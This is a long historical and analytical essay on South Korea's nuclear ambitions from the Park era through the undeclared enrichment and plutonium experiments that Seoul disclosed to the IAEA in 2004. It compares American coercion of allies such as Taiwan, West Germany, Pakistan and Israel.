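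A study finished in June 1978 could not cover later events. In August 1979 Anthony Beilenson, a congressman from California, wrote to the secretary of state that South Korea had obtained drawings, materials and guidance systems for the Atlas Centaur rocket from companies around Los Angeles. Hayes and Moon, who found the letter, say the rocket would have a range of 8,000 kilometers as a missile, which is far more than a war with North Korea would have required. Beilenson was passing on what others had told him, and it is not known what the State Department did about it.

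### Carter's plan to leave

Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977. Within a week he ordered a plan to remove American nuclear weapons from South Korea, and on 9 March he announced that the weapons and American troops would leave over about five years.

From May, South Korean media carried a series of official and officially approved speeches about acquiring nuclear weapons or the option to build them. The CIA thought the speeches were meant to reassure South Koreans that Park was protecting them and to make Washington reconsider. It found no sign that the government was debating whether to build a bomb or had started new research for one. In a separate August memorandum, CIA analysts predicted that a complete nuclear withdrawal would make Park more determined to be militarily self-reliant, and that a sharp break with Washington over the issue could lead him to resume the weapons program.

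The strongest evidence that Carter's withdrawal plan revived actual work is the timing of the missile decision. ADD had permission for the missile by September 1977, the month the first 1,000 American soldiers left. In their original article, Hayes and Moon described the activity after 1976 as partly a response to the withdrawal. The revised version, *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*, came out five weeks later and omitted that explanation. The omission was prudent because ADD had wanted the missile since 1974 and could justify it without a nuclear warhead, though the plan may well have helped its case. There is no similar evidence that the plan revived warhead design.

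Washington tried to make the withdrawal tolerable. Wampler (2017), in *How Do You Solve a Problem like (South) Korea?*, a collection of declassified records, describes a meeting at which Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, offered Park about $1.9 billion in military aid, subject to congressional approval. Brown also offered more aircraft, bigger joint exercises and a combined military command. Park wanted all the compensation in place before the last American forces left, but Brown said he could not promise that. The administration does not seem to have devised the package in response to the talk of a bomb. Christopher (1977), in *Memorandum for Jimmy Carter from Warren Christopher, 'US Policy in Korea'*, was already sending the president papers on compensation on 19 May, the month the speeches began.

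The two governments activated the Combined Forces Command in 1978. An American general already had operational control of South Korean forces, but now he led a joint headquarters in which Korean officers served beside Americans. A U.S. president would have found it much harder to stay out of a war in which an American general commanded one side. But the defense treaty still contained no automatic commitment, so Hayes and Moon go too far when they say the command ensured that the United States would automatically be involved from the start.

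The suspension came about two years before the new command, so the command cannot explain it. At most, the command gave Park a reason not to reverse the suspension, though Hayes and Moon also call it an important factor in his retreat from nuclear weapons.

Carter ultimately withdrew about 1,500 troops, less than 4 percent of the roughly 43,000 that Nixon had left in South Korea. New intelligence estimates in 1979 put North Korea's ground forces at about 70 percent stronger than estimated in 1977, with 2,800 tanks and assault guns instead of 1,900. Carter's own officials used these figures to argue for delay. At a tense summit that June, Park told Carter that any withdrawal was unwise. Carter replied that the planned cuts came to half of one percent of the forces in Korea. This did not address Park's worry, because he valued the troops mainly as a sign that the United States would fight.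 After the summit, Washington suspended further withdrawals until 1981, and Park agreed to spend more on defense.

As far as Wampler's documents show, the new estimates of North Korean strength did far more to change the policy than the talk of a South Korean bomb did. Han argues that the halt removed Park's last credible reason for pursuing nuclear weapons. That may be right, but nobody can test it because Park died less than four months after the halt.

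### Chun's cuts

On 26 October 1979 Kim Jae-kyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot Park dead at dinner. The evidence is against a persistent rumor in South Korea that the American CIA arranged the killing to stop the country from building a bomb. The CIA had found no active weapon design the year before, and a memorandum written the day after the shooting shows American officials still trying to work out which of Park's aides had fired.

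General Chun Doo-hwan seized control in a coup that December, crushed an uprising in the city of Kwangju in May 1980 and became president in August. He badly needed American recognition. Han dates Chun's closure of KAERI to September 1980. Three months later the science ministry renamed it the Korea Advanced Energy Research Institute to remove the word "atomic," and the old name was not restored for almost nine years. Many nuclear scientists lost their jobs. In 1981 Chun's government also dismissed a third of ADD's missile staff.

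Hayes and Moon attribute the cuts to Chun's wish for support from Ronald Reagan's administration. If Han's date is right, this explains only the later cuts, because in September 1980 Carter was still president and the election was two months away. Chun seems to have wanted the goodwill of whoever governed in Washington, but he did not always comply with American requests. In December, when Brown urged him to spare the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung, whom a court had sentenced to death, Chun answered that the sentence should be carried out if the court confirmed it. He later commuted it, after Reagan took office. The nuclear program had been Park's project, and Chun probably lost little by giving it up.

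In 1978, the CIA wrote that Seoul would have to decide what to do with its investment in nuclear researchers. Chun later dismissed many of them, which did more lasting damage to the weapons option than Park's suspension had done, because a successor could have reopened an institute more easily than reassembled a scattered team.

Some of the work still went on, although Han writes that KAERI kept to commercial power projects and avoided all fuel-cycle research for those nine years. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* reports that in 1982 South Korea separated a small amount of plutonium from 2.5 kilograms of irradiated depleted uranium. It also made 150 kilograms of uranium metal during the 1980s. These were laboratory quantities, but Seoul did not tell the IAEA about them until 2004.

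### The renunciations of 1991 and 1992

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea. He hoped that North Korea, which Washington increasingly suspected of developing a bomb, would show restraint in return.

In the 1970s the CIA had expected such a withdrawal to push Seoul toward building its own weapons, but this one did not. Carter had planned to withdraw ground troops as well, while Bush left American conventional forces in place. South Korea was also much stronger than it had been under Park. In November 1991, with American encouragement, Seoul responded by declaring that it would not produce, possess, store, deploy or use nuclear weapons. It also said it intended to do without reprocessing and enrichment plants, even for peaceful purposes.

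The two Koreas negotiated a joint declaration in December 1991, signed it on 20 January 1992 and brought it into force on 19 February. Both promised not to "test, manufacture, produce, receive, possess, store, deploy, or use nuclear weapons." South Korea had already been bound by the NPT for almost seventeen years, so this promise added little to its obligations. The more important promise was not to possess reprocessing or enrichment facilities, which the NPT allows. South Korea therefore gave up the right to own the kind of reprocessing plant that Park had tried to buy from France.

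Han criticizes the declaration for lacking inspection provisions that could enforce it. North Korea continued its secret nuclear work and in 1993 threatened to leave the NPT.

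## Why Seoul gave way

Park's government gave up the French reprocessing plant in January 1976, and in December he suspended Project 890, the work on warheads and missiles. A good explanation of these retreats has to account for the timing of both, and for why the weapons teams kept working during the eleven months between them without any prospect of a plant.

Historians and political scientists have offered five explanations. More than one can be true, but they lead to different expectations about when Park should have given way and what he should have given up:

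| Explanation | When he should give way | What he should give up |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing American credit and protection | Soon after the threats become harder to dismiss | What the Americans named, and little else |
| Renewed American reassurance | After a new promise of protection, with a relapse if the promise weakens | The whole weapons effort, since he no longer needs it |
| An economy dependent on foreign markets | As soon as the program endangers trade and loans, if he starts one at all | Anything that could provoke sanctions |
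| A weak program with no urgent need | When he learns how poor the results are | The parts that are failing |
| A price worth taking | Once the two sides agree on compensation | The item for sale |

### What changed between October and January

In late October 1975 Seoul was still refusing to cancel the plant, but three months later it gave way. In that time South Korea's dependence on exports had not changed and its warhead team had not become less capable, so neither factor can explain the reversal by itself.

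Four things did change. The American administration itself now threatened to withdraw its request for the reactor credits, and it promised talks on reactor fuel. Seoul also learned that President Giscard was holding up the plant, and the Canadian reactor agreement had a January deadline.

Choi and Lee give most weight to France, concluding that Seoul gave up once it was clear that Giscard would not honor the contract. This explains why Park lost little by canceling, but not why he canceled, since he could have left the stalled contract in place and waited for a friendlier government in Paris. The American and Canadian threats gave him a reason not to wait, because every month of delay put two power reactors at risk.

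The fear of losing American support therefore fits both the timing and the content of the January decision well. Park gave up the plant named in the American request and kept the weapons teams, which were not in it. But the evidence is much stronger for fear of losing credit than for fear of losing protection. American officials only hinted that the alliance was in danger, and because most of the Korean papers are missing, historians can only guess how Park interpreted the hints.

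Many scholars also credit American reassurance. Choi and Lee summarize this view as holding that Seoul accepted the American terms after President Ford promised to keep American troops and nuclear weapons in South Korea. They give no date for the promise, and the offers that American officials drew up in 1975 did not include a new guarantee. The existing guarantee did not persuade everyone in Seoul either. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) describes a meeting in mid-1977 at which a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that the United States give his country the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The suggestion baffled the American ambassador because South Korea already had one.

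Reassurance probably did more to keep the program from reviving than to stop it in the first place. If it had caused the halt, Carter's plan to withdraw American troops should have undone it, but the plan did so only in part. Jang, in the 2018 research proposal *Nuclear Re-proliferation and Reversal*, calls the outcome of 1976 a temporary success and writes that Park reconsidered a nuclear option under Carter, though less assertively than before. Missile work resumed in 1977, but the CIA found no sign of renewed warhead design.

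The political scientist Etel Solingen, by Choi and Lee's account, argues that South Korea, Japan and Taiwan stopped because they relied on a world market led by the United States and could lose access to it by building weapons. A closed economy such as North Korea's has less to lose. Her argument explains well which countries end up with bombs, but it doesn't explain the timing of Park's decisions. He had already tied South Korea's growth to exports when he approved the plutonium plan in 1972, so the same dependence should have stopped him from starting. He probably expected to keep the program secret or to get away with it. Dependence on foreign money began to matter once American officials attached a financial penalty to the plant.

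The CIA said that the weapons laboratory had produced poor results and that the country had no immediate need for a bomb. This explains Park's decision to suspend the warhead project in December 1976 better than it explains the decision to give up the French plant that January. The warhead project was going badly, and within a year of suspending it Park let the more promising missile work resume. Lanoszka agrees that the state of the program made South Korea "an easy target" for the United States. But the program's weakness does not explain why Seoul defended the French plant for five months, because the program was weak largely for lack of plutonium, and the plant would have supplied some.

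The hope of compensation explains Seoul's delay better than its decision to cancel. Choi and Jang argue that Park was willing to stop in return for compensation. Seoul did bargain, and Choi and Lee say it worked closely with the French atomic energy commission to get as much as it could from Washington before giving way. But South Korean and American nuclear officials met to discuss further American help in February and June 1976, after Seoul had already canceled, and the two governments held no talks afterwards on revising their nuclear agreement. If compensation had been Seoul's main aim, it would probably have secured it before canceling. Canceling chiefly secured the financing for Kori-2 and the Canadian reactor, both of which Seoul had expected to get before the dispute began.

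### Guarantees and threats in other alliances

One case cannot show whether threats or guarantees usually matter more. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany's interest in the bomb between 1954 and 1969. Gerzhoy argues that an ally with a dangerous neighbor will want a bomb even if its patron protects it, because it can never be sure that the protection will last. Many scholars had assumed that strong enough protection would remove the need for a bomb. To stop the ally from building one, Gerzhoy argues, the patron has to threaten to withdraw its protection and promise to keep it in place if the ally complies. Whether this works depends on how much the ally relies on the patron's forces.

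In *Article Review 50*, a review of Gerzhoy's article, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2016) repeats its finding that 12 of 27 American clients (44 percent) explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The 12 included South Korea, Taiwan, West Germany, Britain and France, all of which had hosted American troops and nuclear weapons. This suggests that security guarantees alone were not enough to keep clients from seeking nuclear weapons.

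Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro defend a more demanding version of the guarantee argument. In a 2014 article that Miller quotes, they say that an ally is unlikely to want the bomb if its patron shares all of its serious security threats and can deal with them. Miller objects that this cannot explain West Germany, which was still interested in the bomb even though its only serious threat, the Soviet Union, also threatened the United States. The theory fits South Korea better. Nixon had not retaliated for North Korean attacks and was seeking better relations with China, so Park had good reason to think that Washington did not see his enemies as he did.

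Lanoszka, who compares West Germany, Japan and South Korea, is more skeptical about what a patron can achieve. He counts about thirty states that at least considered nuclear weapons after 1945, more than half of them American allies. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had considered them, compared with one of seven Warsaw Pact members. In his view, allies judge a guarantee mainly by the troops on their soil rather than the nuclear weapons stationed there, and a large withdrawal that the patron decides on alone can set off a weapons program. This fits the South Korean record well, since Park's interest in nuclear weapons grew after Nixon removed a division, while Seoul stayed calm in 1991 when the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons but kept troops there.

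Gerzhoy and Lanoszka disagree most sharply about threats to abandon an ally. Lanoszka doubts that such a threat can dissuade an ally that wants the bomb because it fears abandonment. He thinks the threat can make matters worse and that a patron does better to use its economic and technological power.

The answer depends on whether the ally can avoid the loss by complying. As with the Kori-2 credits, the threat's strength depends on the gap between *p*, the chance of loss after defiance, and *q*, the chance after compliance. Tying withdrawal to the bomb raises *p*, but withdrawing for other reasons, as Nixon did and Carter planned to do, raises *q*, which weakens any later threat and makes a bomb more attractive. So Gerzhoy's mechanism can work, but only if the ally believes it will be safe after complying. South Korea does not settle the argument, because the open threat there was financial,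 the kind Lanoszka favors.

Korda (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of allied programs. A patron that relies only on guarantees or only on threats is likely to leave its ally hedging, or keeping a route to the bomb open without taking it. Neither Korda nor Gerzhoy settles how much assurance is enough. Miller complains that Gerzhoy does not say how many troops a patron must station or what kind of military consultation it must offer.

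### Why successful threats are hard to count

Counting only the cases in which the United States punished a country for its nuclear program understates how well threats work. Suppose ten countries that depend on a patron would start weapons programs if left alone. The patron announces that it will cut off aid to any country that does. Eight drop the idea. Two want the bomb badly enough to go ahead, and they continue after the aid stops. A researcher who looks only at sanctioned countries finds two failures and no successes, although the threat prevented eight of the ten programs.

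The numbers are invented, but Miller thinks something like this happened. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law, sanctions have failed to stop programs already under way but have deterred countries from starting new ones. This is a selection effect, because the countries that end up under sanctions are the ones that expected them and decided to bear them.

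Miller looks for programs that never began by comparing countries that depend on the United States with countries that do not, before and after the policy changed. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), he reports that dependent countries have been less likely to pursue weapons since the late 1970s, and he attributes most of the worldwide decline in new programs to this deterrence. According to a Brown University profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

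The fall is large, but other things changed besides American sanctions. Exporters tightened their rules after 1974, more countries joined the NPT, and the Cold War ended. Countries that depend on the United States for trade and arms also tend to have its protection, so that protection may partly explain a statistical link between dependence and restraint. Lanoszka also questions whether other governments learned from what happened to South Korea and Taiwan. The United States pressed both quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments may not have noticed. His objection applies less to the laws Congress passed from 1976 onward, which were public.

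Miller also argues that a threat can stop a program already under way only if the country depends on the United States and underestimated the risk of punishment when it started. A leader who expected sanctions from the start has no new reason to stop when they arrive. South Korea fits these conditions closely. Park's staff had expected Washington to tolerate a South Korean capability, as it had Israel's, until the campaign of 1975 showed them they were wrong. Their expectation had been reasonable in the early 1970s, since Congress had not yet passed its sanctions laws and, as Miller notes in his review, the United States had little reputation for enforcing nonproliferation.

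This also means the United States may find it hard to repeat its success with South Korea. A government that starts a nuclear weapons program today knows how the United States pressured Park, so it has probably prepared for similar pressure.

### Taiwan and West Germany, Pakistan and Israel

Taiwan began a secret weapons program in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test, and bought a research reactor from Canada. In September 1976 it agreed under American pressure to dismantle the program, but it then resumed work. In December 1987 Chang Hsien-yi, who was deputy director of its nuclear research institute and had been working for the CIA, defected to the United States with a cache of documents. Washington made Taiwan shut down the program, which by one later estimate was a year or two from a deliverable weapon.

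Taiwan's program was thus far more advanced than Park's, and the American guarantee was far weaker, since the United States had ended its defense treaty with Taiwan in 1980. American pressure still succeeded, so a feeble program and a firm guarantee cannot both be essential. Taiwan, like South Korea, depended on the United States, and few other governments would risk China's anger by selling it arms. The weak guarantee may help explain why Taiwan restarted its program after 1976, and without an informant Washington might have learned of this too late.

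West Germany differed from South Korea mainly in receiving more reassurance. The United States stationed hundreds of thousands of troops there, along with nuclear weapons to which German soldiers had physical access. It also discussed a Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet whose nuclear missiles the allies would control jointly. When President Lyndon Johnson dropped that idea, Miller notes, Bonn again showed interest in nuclear weapons before signing the NPT in 1969. West Germany could not replace American protection against the Soviet Union, so the threat of losing it was powerful. The Americans also asked less of West Germany than of Park. It had to give up the bomb but kept the right to enrich and reprocess, so it could comply and still have much of the technology.

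American priorities changed in the case of Pakistan. In 1978 France backed out of selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant, as it had earlier with South Korea, but Pakistani engineers were already building centrifuges from designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from a European enrichment company. The United States cut off aid in 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan as a route for arms to the Afghan resistance. President Reagan's administration resumed aid on a large scale while the nuclear program continued. By 1990, when the United States cut off aid again, Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could build a bomb. Pakistan tested several nuclear weapons in 1998.

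Unlike Park, Pakistan could also get around the suppliers. But that alone does not explain the outcome. For most of the 1980s the United States did not seriously try to impose the loss it had threatened, and Pakistan had learned that Washington wanted something else more than an end to its nuclear program.

Israel is the clearest case of pressure that Washington chose not to sustain. Robert Kelly (2025) writes in *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* that the United States never punished Israel. He is wrong to add that Washington never challenged it, because in 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned Israel's prime minister that American support would be in serious jeopardy if the United States could not get reliable information about the reactor at Dimona. But most historians think that in 1969 Nixon privately accepted an Israeli nuclear arsenal that would be neither tested nor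 announced.

The United States also had less to threaten Israel with while Israel was developing its bomb. Israel had no American defense treaty or garrison to lose, and it got its reactor and most of its advanced aircraft from France. By the time it relied heavily on American arms, after the 1967 war, it had probably assembled its first nuclear devices.

### Coercing a fellow democracy

Park was a dictator, but South Korea has been a democracy since the late 1980s. Kelly argues that this change has made American coercion more damaging to the United States. Liberal democracies, he writes, see themselves as a community whose members settle disputes without threats, and the United States claims to lead that community. He classes a liberal state's coercion of an illiberal one as "contested" and its coercion of another liberal state as "illegitimate." By this classification, the pressure Washington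 put on Park would break a stronger norm if it were used on an elected government in Seoul.

His model has three steps. The ally justifies seeking nuclear weapons on grounds that other democracies can accept, usually its own survival. The United States then tries to dissuade it with counterarguments and extra reassurance. If that fails, Washington must either coerce the ally, which betrays American principles, or accommodate it, which sacrifices the American interest in nonproliferation.

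Kelly places South Korea between the second and third steps. In the Washington Declaration of 2023, the United States promised regular consultation on nuclear matters and more visits by its bombers and ships, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. South Korean officials stopped hinting that the country might build a bomb, but public opinion did not change. In a 2024 survey by the Asan Institute, a research organization in Seoul, 70.9 percent favored South Korean nuclear weapons. Only 46.8 percent were confident that the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend South Korea if that risked a nuclear attack on America.

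Some of the damage he expects is practical. A resentful South Korea could restrict American use of its bases, do less to help defend Taiwan, or demand better terms for the alliance. Other countries that Washington wants as partners against China, such as India and Indonesia, might conclude that it bullies its friends. Washington could accommodate South Korea in stages, first tolerating a legal exit from the NPT, then nuclear latency, and accepting South Korean weapons only if North Korea refused to negotiate. Kelly reports that Robert Einhorn, a former American nonproliferation official who opposes a South Korean bomb, still expects Washington to accommodate one.

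West Germany is the hardest case for this argument because it was a liberal democracy and a close ally, yet the United States coerced it successfully. Pakistan was under military rule for most of the years when Washington overlooked its nuclear program. Kelly mentions both, calling Pakistan partially democratic. Across these cases, how much an ally depended on the United States and what Washington needed from it at the time predict American behavior better than the ally's system of government.

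Kelly could reply that his model describes the drawbacks of coercion for the United States, which may sometimes accept them. He acknowledges that the model is less definite than theories based on power alone. But if both coercion and accommodation are consistent with the model, neither outcome can test it. He also concedes that South Korea remains vulnerable to American pressure. It is close to nuclear-armed dictatorships, has no acceptable alternative patron and exports heavily to the United States. Washington could restrict trade, withdraw troops, cut off nuclear supplies or tighten visas, and Kelly doubts that South Korean leaders would risk these penalties.

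The practical costs he lists are more convincing than the normative ones, though a dictatorship with useful bases could impose many of them too. Democracy probably matters mainly because an elected president who had promised voters a bomb would have to back down in public, which would make the same American threat harder to obey. Park controlled the press and could abandon a secret plan without explaining himself to anyone.

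### When a patron's coercion succeeds

In the South Korean, Taiwanese and West German successes, the ally could not replace what the United States provided, and Washington cared enough about stopping the bomb to keep pressing. Pakistan in the 1980s lacked the second condition, and Israel in the 1960s largely lacked both. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that conditions 1 and 2 below are close to necessary. The other conditions make success more likely or help it last. None of the seven conditions is specific to nuclear weapons.

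1. The ally depends on the patron for something it cannot replace in time. This can be military protection, credit, fuel or equipment. What matters is who else could supply it and how long a switch would take.

2. The patron wants to stop the technology more than it wants the ally's help with anything else, even after counting the damage that coercion would do to the alliance. This can change quickly, as it did for Pakistan when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

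3. The threat is specific and the ally believes it. Seoul refused twice while it could still hope that a friendly administration would win Congress over. Threats are most effective against a government that did not expect them when it began.

4. The ally believes that complying will spare it the loss. A patron that is already withdrawing its support for other reasons has little left to threaten. Rewards matter here too, and Miller (2019) argues that any relief from sanctions after a bargain should be prompt and meaningful.

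5. Other suppliers refuse to sell the technology, and the ally cannot build it at home. France's refusal hurt South Korea much more than it hurt Pakistan, which had centrifuge designs of its own.

6. The patron can tell whether the ally has stopped. In Taiwan it took a spy.

7. Stopping is cheap for the ally. It is cheaper early in a program, when few people and little money are committed, and when the patron leaves the ally a useful substitute or a way to retreat without humiliation.

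## The undeclared experiments disclosed in 2004

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory had enriched uranium in 2000. In March it had admitted that other scientists had separated plutonium in 1982. Neither experiment produced nearly enough material for a bomb, but Seoul had not reported either one. The enrichment also took place eight years after South Korea had promised not to have enrichment facilities.

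People have described this work as an undeclared activity, a failure to report, non-compliance and a weapons program, but these terms mean different things. An undeclared activity is nuclear work that a state has not told the IAEA about, and it does not necessarily break any rule. Under its original safeguards agreement, South Korea could test separation lasers without telling anyone, provided it used no nuclear material. A failure to report, such as leaving uranium out of the state's accounts, breaks the agreement. Formal non-compliance requires a finding by the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, which must report it to the UN Security Council. Whether the work was a weapons program depends on its purpose, and such a program would break the central promise of the NPT.

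South Korea broke its safeguards agreement with the IAEA by failing to report the experiments. It is harder to tell whether they were the work of curious scientists who kept poor records or of a government quietly keeping open the option of building weapons, because both could leave much the same evidence. The IAEA Board made no finding of non-compliance, and inspectors found no weapons program. But some of the uranium was close to weapon grade, officials had given the IAEA false answers, and the country had once employed a team to design a warhead.

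### How the work came to light

The IAEA devised the Additional Protocol after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program showed how little inspectors learned from checking only what a state declared. A state that accepts the protocol must describe far more of its nuclear activity, including some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, a technique called environmental sampling. Of the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear facilities, 55 have now accepted the protocol (Carlson 2026), but Iran has not.

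South Korea's protocol took effect on 19 February 2004, which gave Seoul 180 days to submit its first declaration. In *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, Kang, Suzuki and Hayes (2004) explain that the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) expected sampling to expose its laser experiments. KAERI admitted the experiments to the science ministry in June. The ministry told the IAEA about them on 23 August, and the public learned of them on 2 September.

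The IAEA had been asking about the lasers for almost two years. It requested visits to KAERI's laser center in Daejeon in December 2002 and April 2003, and Seoul refused both times. In March 2004 South Korean officials let inspectors in but still maintained that the laser research had used no nuclear material, and they did not allow sampling until Seoul had submitted its declaration. This account comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), which Director General Mohamed ElBaradei sent to the Board on 11 November.

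Kang and colleagues concluded that environmental sampling had forced the scientists to disclose their work. The prospect of sampling prompted disclosure of the laser experiments, while the plutonium experiment came to light through samples that inspectors had taken before the Additional Protocol was in force. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from shielded cells at a research reactor in Seoul. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work when the agency asked about it in 1999. Further samples confirmed the result in October 2003, and Seoul admitted the experiment in March 2004, six weeks after the protocol took effect.

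South Korea's August declaration was also incomplete. It omitted some work on converting uranium to metal, which inspectors uncovered themselves, and a chemical enrichment experiment, which Seoul admitted in October after the IAEA asked about published information.

### Separating uranium with lasers

KAERI used a method called atomic vapor laser isotope separation. The nuclei of uranium-235 and uranium-238 differ slightly in mass and size, so their atoms absorb slightly different colors of light. Operators heat uranium metal in a vacuum chamber until it gives off vapor. They then shine precisely tuned lasers through the vapor, so that the uranium-235 atoms absorb the light and most of the uranium-238 atoms do not. An atom that absorbs enough energy loses an electron and becomes positively charged. An electric field pulls the charged atoms onto a collector plate, while the neutral ones drift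 past.

KAERI's scientists worked through these stages over seven years. They tested evaporation in 1993 and 1994, then used spectroscopy from 1994 to 1996 to measure which colors of light uranium vapor absorbs. They separated isotopes in January, February and May 2000, although Seoul's declaration had mentioned only January and February. About fourteen scientists took part in at least ten experiments. The work built on laser research that KAERI had begun in the 1960s and for which South Korea had bought equipment in the 1970s.

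A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so an enrichment plant connects many in series. Lasers can separate the isotopes much more sharply in one pass, which makes the method worrying if a government wants a bomb. It also means the scientists could have reached very high enrichment in a few specks of metal without aiming for it, so that result is weaker evidence of intent than it would be if they had used centrifuges.

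### What the scientists made

The quantities below are those that South Korea declared, and the IAEA found the laser and plutonium figures consistent with its own calculations.

| Work | Dates | Starting material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 grams of uranium dioxide powder | A very small quantity with 0.72 percent uranium-235; the aim was to test whether 3 percent was feasible |
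| Plutonium separation | Fuel irradiated July–December 1981, dissolved April–May 1982 | 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium | About 0.7 grams of plutonium in the fuel, about 98 percent of it plutonium-239 |
| Uranium conversion | 1980s | Uranium recovered mainly from imported phosphate ore | About 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal |
| Laser enrichment | January, February and May 2000 | 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal | About 200 milligrams, averaging 10.2 percent uranium-235 and reaching up to 77 percent |

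The laser product contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Even if all 200 milligrams of product had reached 77 percent enrichment, KAERI would have had to repeat the series of experiments about 160,000 times to produce that much.

The fuel contained 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of the 8-kilogram significant quantity. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, a news article on ElBaradei's report, mistakenly gives this as the amount separated. KAERI scientists processed only part of the dissolved fuel and, by Seoul's account, got a solution of mixed uranium and plutonium containing less than 40 milligrams of plutonium. The IAEA thought their equipment was rudimentary but could have recovered small amounts of pure plutonium. The plutonium had a higher share of plutonium-239 than a weapon needs because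 the fuel spent only 82 days in the reactor.

The uranium metal is the most puzzling part because the laser program does not explain why KAERI made so much of it. The lasers used 3.5 kilograms, and KAERI's laser research in the 1980s concerned a different method, which works on gas molecules. David Albright, a former IAEA inspector, told the *Washington Post* that secret production of uranium metal always raises the worry of weapon components (Linzer 2004, *S. Korea Nuclear Project Detailed*). But the total was small, about 1.5 percent of the 10 tonnes that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity of natural uranium. Inspectors verified the 133 kilograms that remained but could not confirm how much KAERI had made, because it had dismantled its metal laboratories in 1994.

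South Korea said that some of its uranium concentrate came from ore in a former coal mine at Goesan, but a sample tested by the IAEA contained depleted uranium, a by-product of enrichment that does not occur in ore.

### Whether the government knew

South Korea maintained that its government had neither known about nor authorized any of the experiments. By its account, only KAERI's president approved the laser enrichment, which a few scientists carried out as part of a larger project on other elements. Kang and colleagues write that the project's original target was gadolinium-157, which absorbs neutrons. Seoul said that scientists had conducted the plutonium experiment to satisfy their own curiosity.

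There are good reasons to believe that no political leader ordered this work. The scientists produced almost no material, did not scale up, and then dismantled the laser apparatus. Kang and colleagues add that producing uranium for weapons would have required far larger equipment. KAERI's scientists also had their own motive. Many wanted to experiment with enrichment and reprocessing and resented limits that Japan did not face, Kang told the Los Angeles Times in *Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea*. Kim Chul, who had led the reprocessing project of the 1970s and still kept its blueprints in his study, told Time, "We should own that technology."

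One reason for doubt is that the official explanations kept changing. On 2 September, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004), the science ministry said that the experiment belonged to a project to make civilian nuclear fuel with lasers, which is not the same as purifying gadolinium. On 8 September KAERI's president, Chang In-soon, said publicly that none of the uranium was enriched much above the average, though Seoul had already told the IAEA about the 77 percent enrichment. A diplomat close to the IAEA told the Arms Control Association that more senior officials had probably known, citing the fourteen government scientists, the expensive equipment and the earlier deception.

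The refused visits are weaker evidence than they look, because they were voluntary and a ministry that believed KAERI's assurances could have refused the IAEA's requests on legal grounds. The false plutonium records are also ambiguous. In May 1982 South Korea listed the fuel as still in the reactor, when KAERI was already dissolving it. In 1983 it wrote the fuel off as never irradiated, although it had earlier reported the irradiation to the IAEA. The ministry later blamed an error. A careful cover-up would probably not have contradicted a record that inspectors already held, but two false entries about the same few fuel pins are hard to explain as carelessness.

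The evidence shows that the head of a state institute knew about the enrichment, but not that anyone above him did. This matters for judging whether South Korea was again seeking a bomb, but much less for judging whether it broke its safeguards agreement, which binds the state regardless of what its ministers know.

### Why the Board made no finding

ElBaradei called the failures to report "a matter of serious concern." He did not use the word non-compliance or say, as he had of Iran and Libya, that South Korea had breached its obligation to comply with its agreement. On 26 November the Board endorsed a statement by its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, instead of passing a resolution. In the statement, the Board shared ElBaradei's concern, noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and welcomed South Korea's cooperation (IAEA 2004).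 The Board did not refer the case to the Security Council.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, thinks this was a mistake. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009) argues that a state is in non-compliance if it fails to declare nuclear material over a long period or deliberately conceals it. South Korea had used undeclared material for years and had taken steps that could be read as concealment. He thinks politics played a dominant role in the decision. Seoul was taking part in the six-party talks on North Korea's weapons, and a referral would have been embarrassing. North Korea was already saying it could not discuss its own program until the truth about the South's experiments came out. The Board had also not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that Seoul also lobbied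 hard.

A referral to the Security Council would not necessarily have led to punishment. In March 2004 the Board found Libya, which had admitted to a secret weapons program, in non-compliance and reported it "for information purposes only," while praising its cooperation. The Security Council then welcomed Libya's decision to disarm. In *Seoul Should Not Fear the United Nations Security Council*, written the week of the Board's meeting on South Korea, Wolfsthal (2004) argued that a referral would have let Seoul demonstrate its openness and shown North Korea how to settle such questions.

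John Carlson, then the head of Australia's safeguards office, defended the Board's right to decide otherwise. The IAEA has no agreed definition of non-compliance. In *Defining Noncompliance*, Carlson argues that the term should cover only breaches that matter for the spread of weapons, because otherwise the Security Council would receive cases unrelated to international peace. He acknowledges that South Korea produced fissile material without declaring it, but finds no weapons purpose, no intention to scale up and no obstruction of inspectors.

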